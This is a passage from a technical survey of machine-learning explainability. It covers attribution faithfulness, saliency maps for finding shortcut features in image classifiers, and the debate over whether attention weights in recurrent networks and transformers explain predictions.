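| 12, 3, 2, 1 | Features 1 and 2 | **0** | 19 | 14 |
| 2, 4, 3, 1 | Features 2 and 3 | 25.5 | **13** | 15 |
| 2, 1, 4, 3 | Features 3 and 4 | 28 | 14 | **19** |

Each explanation is best on one measure. The scores in the top row exactly match the effects of removing single features, so their infidelity is zero. But features 1 and 2 alone give the model a score of only 1, so they have the worst sufficiency. The example has no noise or sampling error, so more careful measurement would not settle which explanation is best.

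Shanklin and colleagues conclude that faithfulness is an incomplete requirement. An explanation must be accurate about the model, but a list of scores or words does not determine what it should be accurate about. People therefore have to choose a measure based on how they will use the explanation. This is convincing for the review with two damning words, where the two measures test different things. It is less convincing for the MRI scans, since a doctor has no obvious reason to care about the effect of black patches rather than white ones. Shanklin and colleagues allow for such cases, saying that the choice of replacement may sometimes be a matter of measurement error.

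### Choosing the reasons in a credit notice

Shanklin and colleagues asked how far a particular use can settle these choices. They examined a procedure that researchers at the US bank Wells Fargo proposed for notices to rejected credit applicants. By law, these notices must give the principal reasons for the rejection. The procedure groups related features into factors, such as credit history, and compares the applicant with an approved reference profile. It then uses Shapley values to divide the difference between their model scores among the factors, and the notice lists the factors with the largest shares.

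Shanklin and colleagues argue that the purpose of the notice largely determines what the reference should be. The notice has to explain why the lender rejected the applicant instead of approving them, and it should help the applicant see where they fell short. A reference close to the approval threshold suits both aims. It also fits one of the regulator's example methods, which uses applicants who only just passed. The bank's procedure allows such a reference, but the bank's researchers illustrated the procedure with a more favourable profile, at the 75th percentile for every feature.

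The purpose of the notice does not settle how to treat factors that act together. In Shanklin and colleagues' example, a short credit history and heavy credit use add 4 points to an applicant's risk score, but only when both are present. Missed payments independently add 3 points, and recent credit enquiries independently add 2.5. Shapley values divide the 4 points equally, giving 2 to each factor, so a notice with two reasons lists missed payments and enquiries. Yet correcting either the credit history or the credit use would lower the score by 4 points, more than correcting either listed factor. If the lender's record of the applicant's credit use were wrong, the notice would give the applicant no reason to check it.

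Ranking factors by the effect of correcting each one alone would solve this problem but could miss factors that have a joint effect. Suppose a model adds a penalty if either of two factors is bad, and an applicant has both. Correcting one leaves the penalty in place, just as deleting "awful" leaves "terrible" in the review, so neither factor would appear in the notice. The law does not specify how to divide a joint effect between two factors. Shanklin and colleagues therefore leave the question open, but say that a lender using Shapley values should have to justify dividing joint effects that way.

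## Do saliency maps help people find a network's faults?

Removal tests have not settled which saliency maps are faithful, but a developer may have the more practical concern of whether the maps would help them notice that a network relies on a spurious feature. Researchers call such a network a "Clever Hans" predictor, after a horse that seemed to understand human language. According to *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), Hans relied on the questioners' facial expressions and could not answer without seeing their faces.

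### A copyright tag on pictures of horses

The best-known success with saliency maps comes from *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019), which compared two classifiers of photographs from PASCAL VOC, a standard collection with 20 classes. One was a neural network, and the other was a Fisher vector classifier, an older design that summarises an image's local patterns and passes the summary to a linear model. They recognised horses about equally well, with an average precision of 81.6% for the network and 80.5% for the Fisher vector classifier.

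The neural network's map, made with layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), highlighted the horse and rider, but the Fisher vector classifier's LRP map highlighted the lower left corner of the photograph, which contained a copyright tag. About a fifth of the horse photographs had such a tag, and nobody had noticed in almost a decade of using the collection.

The researchers used the maps to decide where to look, then confirmed the fault by editing photographs. When they removed the tag, the Fisher vector classifier no longer recognised the horse, while the neural network's output hardly changed. When they added the tag to a photograph of a Ferrari, the classifier's output changed from "car" to "horse". These edits are stronger evidence than the maps, since maps from several versions of LRP depend little on a network's later layers.

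The neural network was faulty too, because it had learned to treat plain blue padding as a sign of an aeroplane. Its software padded photographs to make them square, and in pictures of aeroplanes the padding was mostly this colour. Changing the padding strongly affected the network's output. Lapuschkin and colleagues missed this fault when they inspected maps for all 20 classes by eye. They found it with a program that groups similar maps from a whole data set, so that a person can examine each group instead of thousands of separate maps.

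### Letters and arrows on chest X-rays

In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) trained networks the same way as several published COVID-19 detectors. The 408 positive X-rays came from scientific publications and websites, and the 112,120 negative ones from a single US hospital. Any consistent difference between the two sources could therefore help a network give the right answer.

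The first sign of a fault was that the networks lost half of their predictive performance on X-rays from Spanish hospitals. Saliency maps then suggested a reason. They sometimes highlighted the lungs, but frequently highlighted the markers that label the patient's left and right sides. They also highlighted the edges of the image and arrows that appeared only in the positive X-rays.

To test these suggestions, DeGrave and colleagues swapped the markers between a positive and a negative X-ray. This changed the networks' output significantly more than swapping random patches of the same size. Moving the collarbone region to the top of the image raised the predicted odds of COVID-19. They also trained generative networks to make negative X-rays look positive and vice versa. These networks changed the lungs, as a radiologist would expect, but they also frequently added or removed markers and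 annotations.

Testing on other hospitals' data could not have shown which features were responsible for the problem, and some shortcuts, such as recognising the patient's sex, might work in those hospitals too. The maps helped by narrowing down what to test. *Multi-centre benchmarking of deep learning models for COVID-19 detection in chest x-rays* reports that maps highlighted heart monitor wires and annotations as well as relevant parts of the chest. It describes the highlighted wires and annotations only as possible signs of shortcuts, and a map alone cannot establish more than that.

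### Faults that researchers planted

Researchers can plant a fault in a network and see how often people look at the maps and miss it, which successful cases do not show. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020), in *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, trained a network to distinguish birds from dogs after placing every bird against a sky and every dog in a bamboo forest. When shown backgrounds with no animal in them, the network labelled 97% as the animal that had appeared there in training. Most of the 15 attribution methods they tested clearly highlighted the background.

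The methods were much less useful for finding mislabelled training images. The researchers gave 10% of the images the wrong label and compared maps of the same image from networks trained with the right and the wrong label. The maps looked alike for every method, with a structural similarity (SSIM) of 0.73 to 0.99, where 1 means identical.

They then asked 54 people to act as quality testers for a company selling animal classifiers. Participants saw photographs of dogs, the network's predictions and saliency maps, and said, on a scale from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"), whether they would recommend the network for sale. The table gives the median ratings.

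| Network | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated Gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| No planted fault | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Relies on the background | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Trained with wrong labels | 1 | 2 | 1 |

The gradient and SmoothGrad maps seem to have helped people notice the problem with the background. Most participants said the maps did not highlight what they expected, but some still recommended the network. Participants rejected the network trained with wrong labels more firmly, mainly because they could see that its predictions were wrong. Adebayo and colleagues note that people might rely less on the predictions if they knew less about the subject than they do about dog breeds. All the participants saw maps, so the study cannot show how much worse they would have done without them.

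### Faults that nobody suspects

In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested features less obvious than a background of sky or bamboo, using X-rays of hands and knees and photographs of dogs. They added a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background to the training images of one class. They counted a network as faulty if adding the feature to images of other classes changed more than 85% of its predictions to that class.

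If a user knows about the tag and looks at tagged images, the maps can help. For hand X-rays, the faulty network's gradient maps had an SSIM of 0.65 with an ideal map highlighting only the tag. But the maps of a sound network that did not rely on the tag had an SSIM of 0.56 with the same ideal map. For dogs, the sound network's maps were closer to the ideal map than the faulty network's, at 0.76 against 0.71. A user who saw the tag highlighted could therefore easily mistake a sound network for a faulty one. Blur was hard to detect even when the user knew about it. For hand X-rays, no method's maps had an SSIM above 0.21 with the ideal map.

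In a second experiment, 200 people rated dog classifiers on the same five-point scale. About half of them had trained a machine learning model before. The researchers warned one group about possible spurious features but not the other. Some participants saw only predictions, while others also saw one of three kinds of explanation. SmoothGrad provided saliency maps. TCAV measures how strongly a class score depends on a concept that the user has defined with example images, such as images with a tag. Influence functions list the training images that most affected a prediction. These are the median ratings:

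| Explanation | Sound network, no warning | Sound network, warning | Faulty network, no warning | Faulty network, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influence functions | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

SmoothGrad made people more hesitant about the faulty network, lowering the median from 4 to 3, but did not lead them to reject it. Only people who had both a warning and TCAV rejected the network. TCAV users must supply examples of the tag, so someone must already have thought of it.

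Confirming a suspected fault is much easier than discovering an unknown one. To confirm that a network relies on a tag, a developer can collect tagged images and compute maps for the class that the tag is associated with. Someone who does not suspect the tag has to come across it by chance. If a share $p$ of the images contains the feature, the probability that none of $n$ randomly chosen images contains it is

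$$(1-p)^n.$$

A developer who inspects 10 random horse photographs has about an 11% chance of missing the copyright tag, which appears on a fifth of them. For a feature in 1% of images, the chance of missing it in 10 images is about 90%. The developer would have to inspect about 300 images to have a 95% chance of seeing it, and would then have to recognise it as a problem. Sorting the maps of the whole data set into groups, as Lapuschkin and colleagues did, means that developers don't have to find the right image by luck, but the maps still have to highlight the feature.

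Saliency maps are therefore most useful when the developer already suspects a particular feature. That is also when the developer needs them least, because they can add the feature to some images, remove it from others and run the network again. Adebayo and colleagues used this kind of test, not maps, to establish which of their networks were faulty.

*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) is more optimistic. It proposes a score for comparing types of explanation when the spurious feature is unknown, and argues that some types may detect it effectively. However, even if an explanation contains enough information to distinguish a faulty network from a sound one, people looking at it may not notice the difference.

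### Telling right predictions from wrong ones

A user may also want to know whether a single prediction is correct. Kim, Meister and colleagues (2021), in *HIVE*, tested four explanation methods, of which only Grad-CAM was post hoc, in 19 studies, each with 50 online participants. They hid the class names so that participants had to rely on the explanations. One set of images showed 200 species of bird, which most people cannot tell apart.

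In the first task, participants saw one prediction with its explanation and judged whether the prediction was correct. With Grad-CAM maps of birds, they believed 72.4% of the correct predictions and 67.2% of the wrong ones. With ImageNet photographs, which show more varied objects, the figures were 70.8% and 55.2%. Kim and colleagues attribute these results to confirmation bias, people's tendency to accept evidence that seems to support what they have been told.

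In the second task, participants saw an image and four possible classes, with a map for each class, and had to choose the correct class. For birds, they were right 71.2% of the time when the network's prediction was correct, but only 26.4% of the time when it was wrong, barely better than the 25% expected from guessing. When asked which class the network had predicted, they were right 69.2% of the time when the network was correct and 53.6% of the time when it was wrong. So when the network was wrong, the maps gave people some idea of what it had predicted but almost no help in finding the right answer.

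These results come from people who were not bird experts, and an ornithologist might notice that a map highlights the wrong part of a wing. *On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (2023) objects that HIVE asks people for fine-grained ratings of vague qualities. That objection does not seem to apply to the second task, where participants choose one of four answers.

### Locating disease

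Radiologists have the expertise to check whether a saliency map highlights the disease in an image. *Assessing the (Un)Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging* (Arun, Gaw and colleagues, 2020) tested eight saliency methods on chest X-rays of patients with pneumonia or a pneumothorax (a collapsed lung). It measured how well each map ranked pixels inside the diseased area above those outside it, using the area under the precision-recall curve, where 1 is perfect.

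For comparison, the researchers trained other networks specifically to locate the disease. They also averaged the diseased areas marked on earlier patients' X-rays to make a single map, which they used for every patient.

| Map | Pneumothorax | Pneumonia |
|---|---|---|
| Worst saliency method (smoothed Integrated Gradients) | 0.024 | 0.160 |
| Average of earlier patients | 0.142 | 0.465 |
| Best saliency method (XRAI) | 0.224 | 0.519 |
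| Network trained to locate the disease | 0.404 | 0.596 |

Unsurprisingly, the specially trained networks did best, because they had learned from examples of where the disease was. The comparison with the average reflects worse on saliency maps, because only XRAI, which scores whole regions instead of single pixels, did better than a map that contained no information about the patient.

Saporta, Gui and colleagues, in *Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation* (2022), compared seven saliency methods with radiologists on ten conditions. All seven consistently did worse than the radiologists, according to Ridley, in *Solving the 'black box'*, an article in the radiology trade press. The gap between Grad-CAM and the radiologists was largest for areas of disease that were small or had complex shapes, which is understandable because Grad-CAM's maps are coarse. Grad-CAM located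 disease better when the network was more confident.

Three-dimensional scans may be even harder. In *Medical slice transformer for improved diagnosis and explainability on 3D medical images*, a radiologist examined 150 saliency maps from a standard network. Only 37 highlighted the slice of the scan containing the lesion, and none accurately highlighted the lesion's core.

Even an accurate map may not improve a doctor's decisions. Arun and colleagues cite an earlier study in which clinicians did no better with saliency maps than with the model's prediction alone. A case in *A Concept-informed Interpretable Artificial Intelligence Framework for Breast Ultrasound Diagnosis* (2026) suggests that a map could make correct advice less convincing. The system correctly classified a lesion as malignant, but seven of the eight doctors thought its heatmap highlighted the wrong region, and seven kept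 their original diagnosis of benign. This is a single case that the researchers selected as controversial, and the doctors might have rejected the advice without the heatmap too.

### Localisation and faithfulness

The doctors' objection to the heatmap was about localisation, the degree to which a map highlights the region that people consider relevant. This is different from faithfulness. Suppose a network computes

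$$\text{score} = 0.1 \times \text{tumour} + 0.9 \times \text{scanner mark},$$

where each feature is 1 if present and 0 if absent. If a scan contains both, removing the tumour lowers the score by 0.1 and removing the mark lowers it by 0.9. A faithful map would therefore put only 10% of its total on the tumour, and a doctor might think the method had failed. A map that highlighted only the tumour would have perfect localisation but would hide the network's reliance on the mark.

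Good localisation can also come from the images or the saliency method instead of the network. The average of earlier patients' X-rays located pneumonia fairly well without a network. XRAI localised best in the study by Arun and colleagues, but it failed their version of the randomisation test. After they randomised all the network's weights, XRAI's maps still resembled the originals more than maps of different patients usually resemble each other.

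If a saliency map misses signs of disease, the fault may lie with the network or with the saliency method. *In-Depth Evaluation of Saliency Maps for Interpreting Convolutional Neural Network Decisions* often found little agreement between saliency maps and the parts of the eye that doctors examine for glaucoma. It suggests that the networks' poorer performance on unfamiliar data may be partly responsible, and that saturation can make gradient methods underestimate a region's importance.

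High ratings from doctors do not resolve this ambiguity. In *PulmoX-Net*, clinicians gave 100 Grad-CAM maps of chest X-rays an average of 4.39 out of 5 for clinical plausibility. The network had classified all 100 images correctly, so the ratings do not measure how plausible its maps look when it is wrong.

In *Localization Gains from Explanation Regularization Should Not Be Interpreted as Faithfulness Gains* (October 2026), Akter, Dalla Mura and colleagues tested whether localisation and faithfulness improve together. They used 3,064 brain MRI images from 233 patients, each with one of three types of tumour. They trained one set of networks normally and another with an additional loss that encouraged consistent Grad-CAM maps, so that, for example, flipping an image would flip its map in the same way. The training did not use the tumours' outlines.

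| Measure | Normal training | Training for consistent maps |
|---|---|---|
| Classification accuracy | 93.63% | 94.87% |
| Maps whose highest point is on the tumour | 27.24% | 36.02% |
| Share of the map's total on the tumour | 11.17% | 18.01% |
| Insertion (high is good) | 0.73 | 0.78 |
| Deletion (low is good) | 0.36 | 0.41 |
| Removal of whole regions (high is good) | 0.57 | 0.57 |

Localisation improved on both measures, but of the three faithfulness measures, insertion improved, deletion got worse and the third stayed the same. The changes in insertion and deletion were no larger than the typical variation between splits of the patients. Removal measures are also flawed, as the breast MRI study with black and white patches showed, so these results do not prove that faithfulness stayed the same, but they do show that better localisation is not enough to conclude that faithfulness improved.

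In the most striking case, both sets of networks identified pituitary tumours with over 94% accuracy, but the map's highest point was on the tumour in under 13% of cases. The other areas highlighted may be ones the networks really used. Akter and colleagues cite earlier work showing that a model can predict the tumour type in this data set from information outside the tumour, such as the surrounding anatomy and which slice of the scan someone selected.

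The deletion scores offer some support for this. For normally trained networks, the score was 0.07 for pituitary tumours, compared with 0.69 for meningiomas, another of the three types. Removing the highlighted pixels therefore quickly destroyed the pituitary prediction, although few of those pixels can have been on the tumour. But pituitary predictions may fail quickly whichever pixels are removed. Deleting pixels in random order would help distinguish the two explanations.

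## Attention weights as explanations

A saliency method adds its own calculation to a trained network, and the result depends on choices such as the baseline input. Attention weights seem to avoid this problem because the network computes them as it processes a text, and a researcher only has to display them.

### How attention works

Dzmitry Bahdanau and colleagues introduced attention for machine translation in *Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate* (2014). The translation networks of the time were recurrent, meaning they read a sentence one word at a time and updated a vector of numbers, the hidden state, after each word. One network read the source sentence and another wrote the translation. Attention let the second network draw on the hidden states for all the source words, in different proportions for each word it wrote.

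Text classifiers adopted the same mechanism. Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, set out the usual steps. The network first gives each hidden state $h_t$ a score $s_t$ by comparing it with a query vector $q$, which might represent a question about the text:

$$s_t = v^\top \tanh(W_1 h_t + W_2 q).$$

The vector $v$ and the matrices $W_1$ and $W_2$ hold numbers that the network learns in training. A function called softmax turns the scores into attention weights, which are all positive and add up to 1:

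$$\alpha_t = \frac{e^{s_t}}{\sum_k e^{s_k}}.$$

If a text has two words with scores of 2.2 and 0, their attention weights are about 0.9 and 0.1. The network adds up the hidden states in these proportions and makes its prediction from the total:

$$h_\alpha = \sum_t \alpha_t h_t, \qquad \hat{y} = \sigma(\theta \cdot h_\alpha),$$

where $\theta$ is another learned vector and $\sigma$ turns the result into a probability.

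Transformers do without the recurrent part. Each position in the text has an activation, and the network multiplies it by three learned matrices to get a query, a key and a value vector. To update one position, the network multiplies its query with the key of every position, applies softmax to the results, and adds up the value vectors in those proportions. *Attention Is All You Need* (2017), the paper that introduced the transformer, writes this for all positions at once:

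$$\text{Attention}(Q, K, V) = \text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^\top}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)V.$$

The rows of $Q$, $K$ and $V$ are the queries, keys and values, and $d_k$ is the number of entries in a key. The queries and keys determine the weights, and the values contain the information that is passed between positions.

Each layer runs several of these calculations, called attention heads, in parallel. It adds their results to the activation already at each position (the residual connection) and then processes each position separately with a small feed-forward network. BERT, a language model that many of these studies examined, has 12 layers of 12 heads. For a text of 100 tokens, it computes 144 tables of 10,000 attention weights each, so a single picture can show only a selection or an average of them.

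### Why the weights looked like an explanation

A recurrent classifier with attention produces one positive number per word, and the numbers add up to 1, so they look like ready-made attribution scores. The network also uses these numbers to compute a weighted sum of its hidden states, in which a larger weight gives a hidden state a larger share. Jain and Wallace quote a 2016 paper that called attention "an important way to explain the workings of neural models", and admit that one of them had made similar claims.

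Pictures of attention in transformers strengthened the impression. Kevin Clark and colleagues found heads in BERT that connected verbs with their objects, such as "baked" with "cake", and pronouns with the people they referred to, such as "her" with "lawyer" (recounted in Kadem and Zheng, 2026, *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention*). Nobody had programmed these connections, and they matched what a linguist would draw.

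### Comparing and replacing the weights

Jain and Wallace reasoned that faithful attention weights should agree with other measures of importance, and that different weights should lead to different predictions. They tested both ideas on recurrent networks that read text forwards and backwards. The tasks included classifying film reviews, news and hospital discharge summaries, answering questions, and judging whether one sentence follows from another.

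For the first test, they compared the attention weights with gradient-based scores and with leave-one-out scores, which measure how much the output changes when one word is deleted. They measured agreement with Kendall's tau, a rank correlation equal to the share of word pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders.

| Data set | Gradient | Leave-one-out | Gradient, no recurrent part |
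|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews (negative) | 0.37 | 0.30 | 0.65 |
| Discharge summaries (acute anaemia) | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.81 |
| Newsgroup posts (baseball) | 0.08 | 0.05 | 0.65 |
| Questions about CNN articles | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.48 |

A tau of 0.37 means that the two rankings agree on roughly two thirds of the word pairs, when guessing would give half. The attention weights matched the gradient much better in the networks in the last column, where each hidden state depends on a single word. The agreement may be weaker in recurrent networks because the hidden state for "waste", for example, also contains information about the words around it, so a weight on that hidden state is not a weight on the word alone.

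Gradients and leave-one-out scores have their own faults, and Jain and Wallace do not treat either as ground truth. They also concede that many irrelevant words could add noise to Kendall's tau. But gradients and leave-one-out scores agreed with each other considerably better than either did with attention, and noise alone would not explain that difference.

For the second test, they kept a trained network's hidden states fixed and changed only the attention weights. They shuffled the weights among the words of each text 100 times and recorded the median change in the output. They then searched for weights that differed as much as possible from the originals but changed a classifier's output by no more than 0.01.

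One negative review says "what a waste of time". The original weights highlighted "waste", and the network gave a probability of 0.01 that the review was positive. The search found weights that highlighted "was" instead, and the probability was still 0.01. Shuffling the weights changed the probability by a median of only 0.006. For many texts, the search found weights that differed from the originals by nearly the maximum possible. The main exception was the discharge summaries of patients with diabetes, where changing the weights did change the prediction, probably because a few words in these summaries are decisive.

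### Why different weights can give the same output

Attention weights only matter if the vectors they multiply are different. Write each hidden state as the average $m$ of all the hidden states plus a deviation $d_t$. If $\alpha$ and $\alpha'$ are two sets of weights, the average cancels because both sets add up to 1:

$$\sum_t \alpha_t h_t - \sum_t \alpha'_t h_t = \sum_t (\alpha_t - \alpha'_t)\, d_t.$$

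When the hidden states are close together, any change in the attention weights has only a small effect on their weighted sum. Suppose three hidden states are single numbers, 0.98, 1.00 and 1.02. Weights of 0.9, 0.05 and 0.05 give a sum of 0.983, and the same weights in reverse order give 1.017. The highlight in a heatmap would move from the first word to the last, but the prediction would hardly change. Recurrent networks can easily produce such hidden states, because each state can carry information about the whole text.

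The output can stay the same even if the hidden states differ a lot. A two-class classifier reduces the attention-weighted sum of the hidden states to a single number, and the average film review in the study has 179 attention weights, so many different sets of weights can produce the same number.

### Erasing weights

Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, tested whether attention weights identify the important inputs to the attention layer itself, a weaker requirement than identifying the important words. They set selected weights to zero, rescaled the rest to sum to 1, and checked whether the network's decision changed. The networks sorted reviews or questions into five or ten classes. Some computed attention over words and others over whole sentences.

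In the recurrent networks with attention over sentences, erasing the largest weight changed the decision for only about 9% to 14% of texts, depending on the data set. This effect was surprisingly small, given that most of these texts had few sentences. Erasing the largest weight nearly always had a larger effect than erasing a randomly chosen one, and in the exceptions the two weights tended to be close. But erasing either of two weights often had almost the same effect even when they differed by as much as 0.4.

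Serrano and Smith then erased attention weights one at a time, starting with the largest, until the decision changed. A good ranking should require few erasures. Ranking by attention often took fewer erasures than a random order, but ranking the inputs by gradient usually took fewer still. They trained 16 networks whose hidden states included information about neighbouring words. In every one, the texts on which the gradient ranking took fewer erasures outnumbered those on which attention did by a factor of at least 1.6.

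In networks that treated each word separately, attention did about as well as the gradient or better. This agrees with Jain and Wallace's results for non-recurrent networks. Serrano and Smith conclude that attention "noisily predicts" importance and warn against treating it as the justification for a decision.

### Four tests in reply

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, objected that no network had produced Jain and Wallace's alternative weights. A network computes its attention weights with components trained together with the rest of the network, whereas Jain and Wallace's search chose new weights for each text separately. There may be no single network that could produce all of them. Wiegreffe and Pinter proposed four tests and ran each on some or all of six classification tasks that Jain and Wallace had used.

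The first test replaces the learned weights with equal ones and retrains the network. If the network does just as well, attention was not contributing much, and the task cannot show whether attention explains anything. On the two news tasks, equal weights lowered the F1 score, a measure of accuracy between 0 and 1, by less than 0.01. Wiegreffe and Pinter dropped both tasks, which were among those Jain and Wallace had used to make their case.

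The second test measures how much attention weights vary between networks that differ only in their random starting point. For short film reviews, eight such networks had similar weights. For patients without diabetes, the weights already varied widely, so it is less surprising that a search could find very different ones.

In the third test, a simpler model looks at each word on its own and combines the words using weights that the researchers supply. The fourth trains a complete alternative network to copy the original's predictions while making its attention weights as different as possible. Its loss for each text is

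$$\text{difference in prediction} - \lambda \times \text{difference in attention},$$

where a larger $\lambda$ puts more pressure on the weights to differ. Wiegreffe and Pinter also tried out the alternative networks' weights in the simpler model. The table gives the F1 scores.

| Model and attention weights | Diabetes | Anaemia | Film reviews | Short film reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent, learned weights | 0.775 | 0.938 | 0.902 | 0.831 |
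| Recurrent, equal weights | 0.706 | 0.899 | 0.879 | 0.822 |
| Simple, equal weights | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.863 | 0.812 |
| Simple, its own learned weights | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.888 | 0.817 |
| Simple, recurrent network's weights | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.905 | 0.824 |
| Simple, alternative network's weights | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.700 | 0.592 |

The simpler model did better with the recurrent network's weights than with its own learned weights. It did much worse with the alternative weights, except on the anaemia dataset. Wiegreffe and Pinter infer that ordinary attention weights contain information about which words matter, and so are not arbitrary.

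This is good evidence that the weights pick out words that are useful for the task. It is weaker evidence about what the recurrent network depends on, because the third test, like removing pixels and retraining, measures how well a different model performs. A list of emotional words written by a person might also help the simpler model, and we would learn nothing from that about the recurrent network.

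The fourth test partly supports Jain and Wallace. On all four tasks, Wiegreffe and Pinter could train networks that matched the originals in accuracy and differed from their predictions by only 0.014 to 0.036 on average, but had very different attention weights. For short film reviews, the weights could differ almost without limit without reducing the agreement in predictions. On the other tasks, greater differences in the weights reduced that agreement somewhat, and the alternative weights were less extreme than those Jain and Wallace had found for each text separately.

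### Two meanings of explanation

The two papers agree on more than their titles suggest. Wiegreffe and Pinter found Jain and Wallace's comparison of attention weights with gradients and leave-one-out scores convincing, and they confirmed that alternative weights exist. Jain and Wallace acknowledged that a network might be unlikely to produce the alternative weights they had found, and that a prediction could have more than one good explanation.

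Jain and Wallace disagree with Wiegreffe and Pinter about what an explanation has to be. Jain and Wallace want to know which words are responsible for the output, and they take the existence of alternative weights as a sign that the original ones do not show this. Wiegreffe and Pinter reply that attention offers an explanation, not the only one. If a plausible explanation is enough, alternatives are not a problem, and the way to judge attention is to ask people, which neither pair did. If the explanation has to be faithful, Wiegreffe and Pinter accept that alternatives are a problem and advise caution.

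Wiegreffe and Pinter are right that a second explanation does not make the first one false. In the review with "awful" and "terrible", either word was enough. But the shuffling experiment does not assume that there is only one explanation. If a prediction stays the same however the weights are distributed, their distribution cannot be the reason for it. The objection that shuffled weights are unnatural does little to answer this. Unnatural inputs tend to disrupt a network, as black patches do on a scan, so they could explain a misleading change in the output but are unlikely to explain why it stayed the same.

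Later work has not reached a general conclusion. *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability* (2024) cites researchers who argue that how useful attention is as an explanation depends heavily on the task. In *On the Interpretability of Attention Networks*, Pandey and Vashisht (2022) studied classification tasks in which only a small part of the input determines the right answer, so attention can be checked against that part. They found that ordinary training sometimes produces accurate networks whose attention fails to identify it. Training methods that concentrate the attention weights on fewer parts of the input made the attention more interpretable.

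### The length of the value vectors

The dispute of 2019 was mostly about recurrent networks with one layer of attention over the text. In a transformer, a head's output is a sum of value vectors, each multiplied by its attention weight, so a vector's contribution depends on its length as well as its weight. Suppose a head gives one token a weight of 0.9 and another a weight of 0.1, and their value vectors have lengths of 0.1 and 5. The contributions have lengths of

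$$0.9 \times 0.1 = 0.09 \qquad \text{and} \qquad 0.1 \times 5 = 0.5.$$

A picture of the weights would highlight the first token, but the second contributes more than five times as much.

In *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020) measured these products in BERT, using 992 passages from Wikipedia. The lengths usually varied much less than in the example, by about 22% either side of the average, but they varied systematically. BERT's input marks the end of a passage with a separator, and many heads give this separator very large weights. Its value vectors tended to be short where its weights were large, with a rank correlation of −0.69, so its contribution was generally small. Commas and full stops showed the same pattern more weakly, and common words had shorter vectors than rare ones.

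Including the lengths also made attention more accurate for matching words between languages. Kobayashi and colleagues used a German–English translation network to work out which German word corresponded to each English one. In the best layer, the error rate was 29.8% with the weights alone and 25.0% with the products. fast_align, an established word-matching program, had an error rate of 28.4%.

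The length of a contribution still measures only how much a token adds to one head's output, which can differ from how much the token affects the network's prediction. Two long vectors can cancel out if they point in opposite directions, and later layers may ignore the direction in which a vector points.

### Weights that the output does not determine

The value vectors in a head can make its attention weights impossible to recover from its output. Suppose three tokens have values of 1, 2 and 3. The weights (0.5, 0, 0.5), (0, 1, 0) and (⅓, ⅓, ⅓) all give an output of 2, and so do infinitely many others.

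Brunner, Liu and colleagues (2019) proved in *On Identifiability in Transformers* that, for any sufficiently long text, different attention weights can produce the same output. For the output to stay the same, the changes in the weights, multiplied by their value vectors, must sum to zero in every entry. The changes themselves must also sum to zero so that the new weights still sum to 1. If the value vectors have $d_v$ entries, there are $d_v + 1$ conditions, and a text with more tokens than that always allows a nonzero change that meets them all. Softmax weights are never exactly zero, so a small enough change also keeps them positive. In BERT, $d_v$ is 64, so the result applies to any text of 66 tokens or more.

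Brunner and colleagues suggest subtracting the part of the weights that has no effect on the output and showing the rest, which they call effective attention. In BERT's middle layers, this removed the peak at the separators, consistent with Kobayashi and colleagues' findings. Effective attention may include negative numbers, so its values can no longer be read as shares of a total. *On Explaining with Attention Matrices* (2024) proposes a version that avoids this problem.

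The proof considers only what happens to the weights after a head has computed them. *More Identifiable yet Equally Performant Transformers for Text Classification* (2021) points out that the head computes the weights from queries and keys, and that the size of the keys also affects whether the weights are unique. This resembles Wiegreffe and Pinter's objection, since the head may not have been able to produce an alternative set of weights. Whether or not the weights are unique, a researcher with access to the network can record them instead of inferring them. In practice, the proof means that part of what an attention picture displays may have no effect.

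### Mixing across layers

An attention picture shows links between words only in a transformer's first layer, although people usually read every layer this way. After the first layer, each position contains a mixture of information from several tokens. Brunner and colleagues used gradients to estimate how much of the activation at a position came from the token originally there. In BERT, the median share was 30.6% after the first layer, 14.4% after the sixth and 10.7% after the last. In the last two layers, some other token was the largest contributor at 30% of positions.

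Brunner and colleagues could still identify 93% of the original tokens from the last layer's activations using a simple learned transformation. An attention line between two positions in a late layer therefore connects activations that usually still identify their words but also contain a lot of other information.

Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, proposed attention rollout to trace the mixing back to the input. Rollout averages the heads in each layer $l$ to get one table of weights, $A_l$. It allows for the residual connection by mixing this table equally with the identity matrix $I$, which stands for each position keeping its own activation. It then multiplies the tables for all $L$ layers:

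$$\hat{A}_l = \tfrac{1}{2}A_l + \tfrac{1}{2}I, \qquad R = \hat{A}_L \cdots \hat{A}_2 \hat{A}_1.$$

In a two-layer example with three words, A, B and C, B puts all its first-layer weight on A, while A and C put theirs on themselves. In the second layer, C puts all its weight on B. Under rollout, B is half A and half B after the first layer. After the second, C is half C and half that mixture, so its shares are 0.25 for A, 0.25 for B and 0.5 for C. C never puts weight on A directly, so a plot of the second layer's weights would not show the connection between them.

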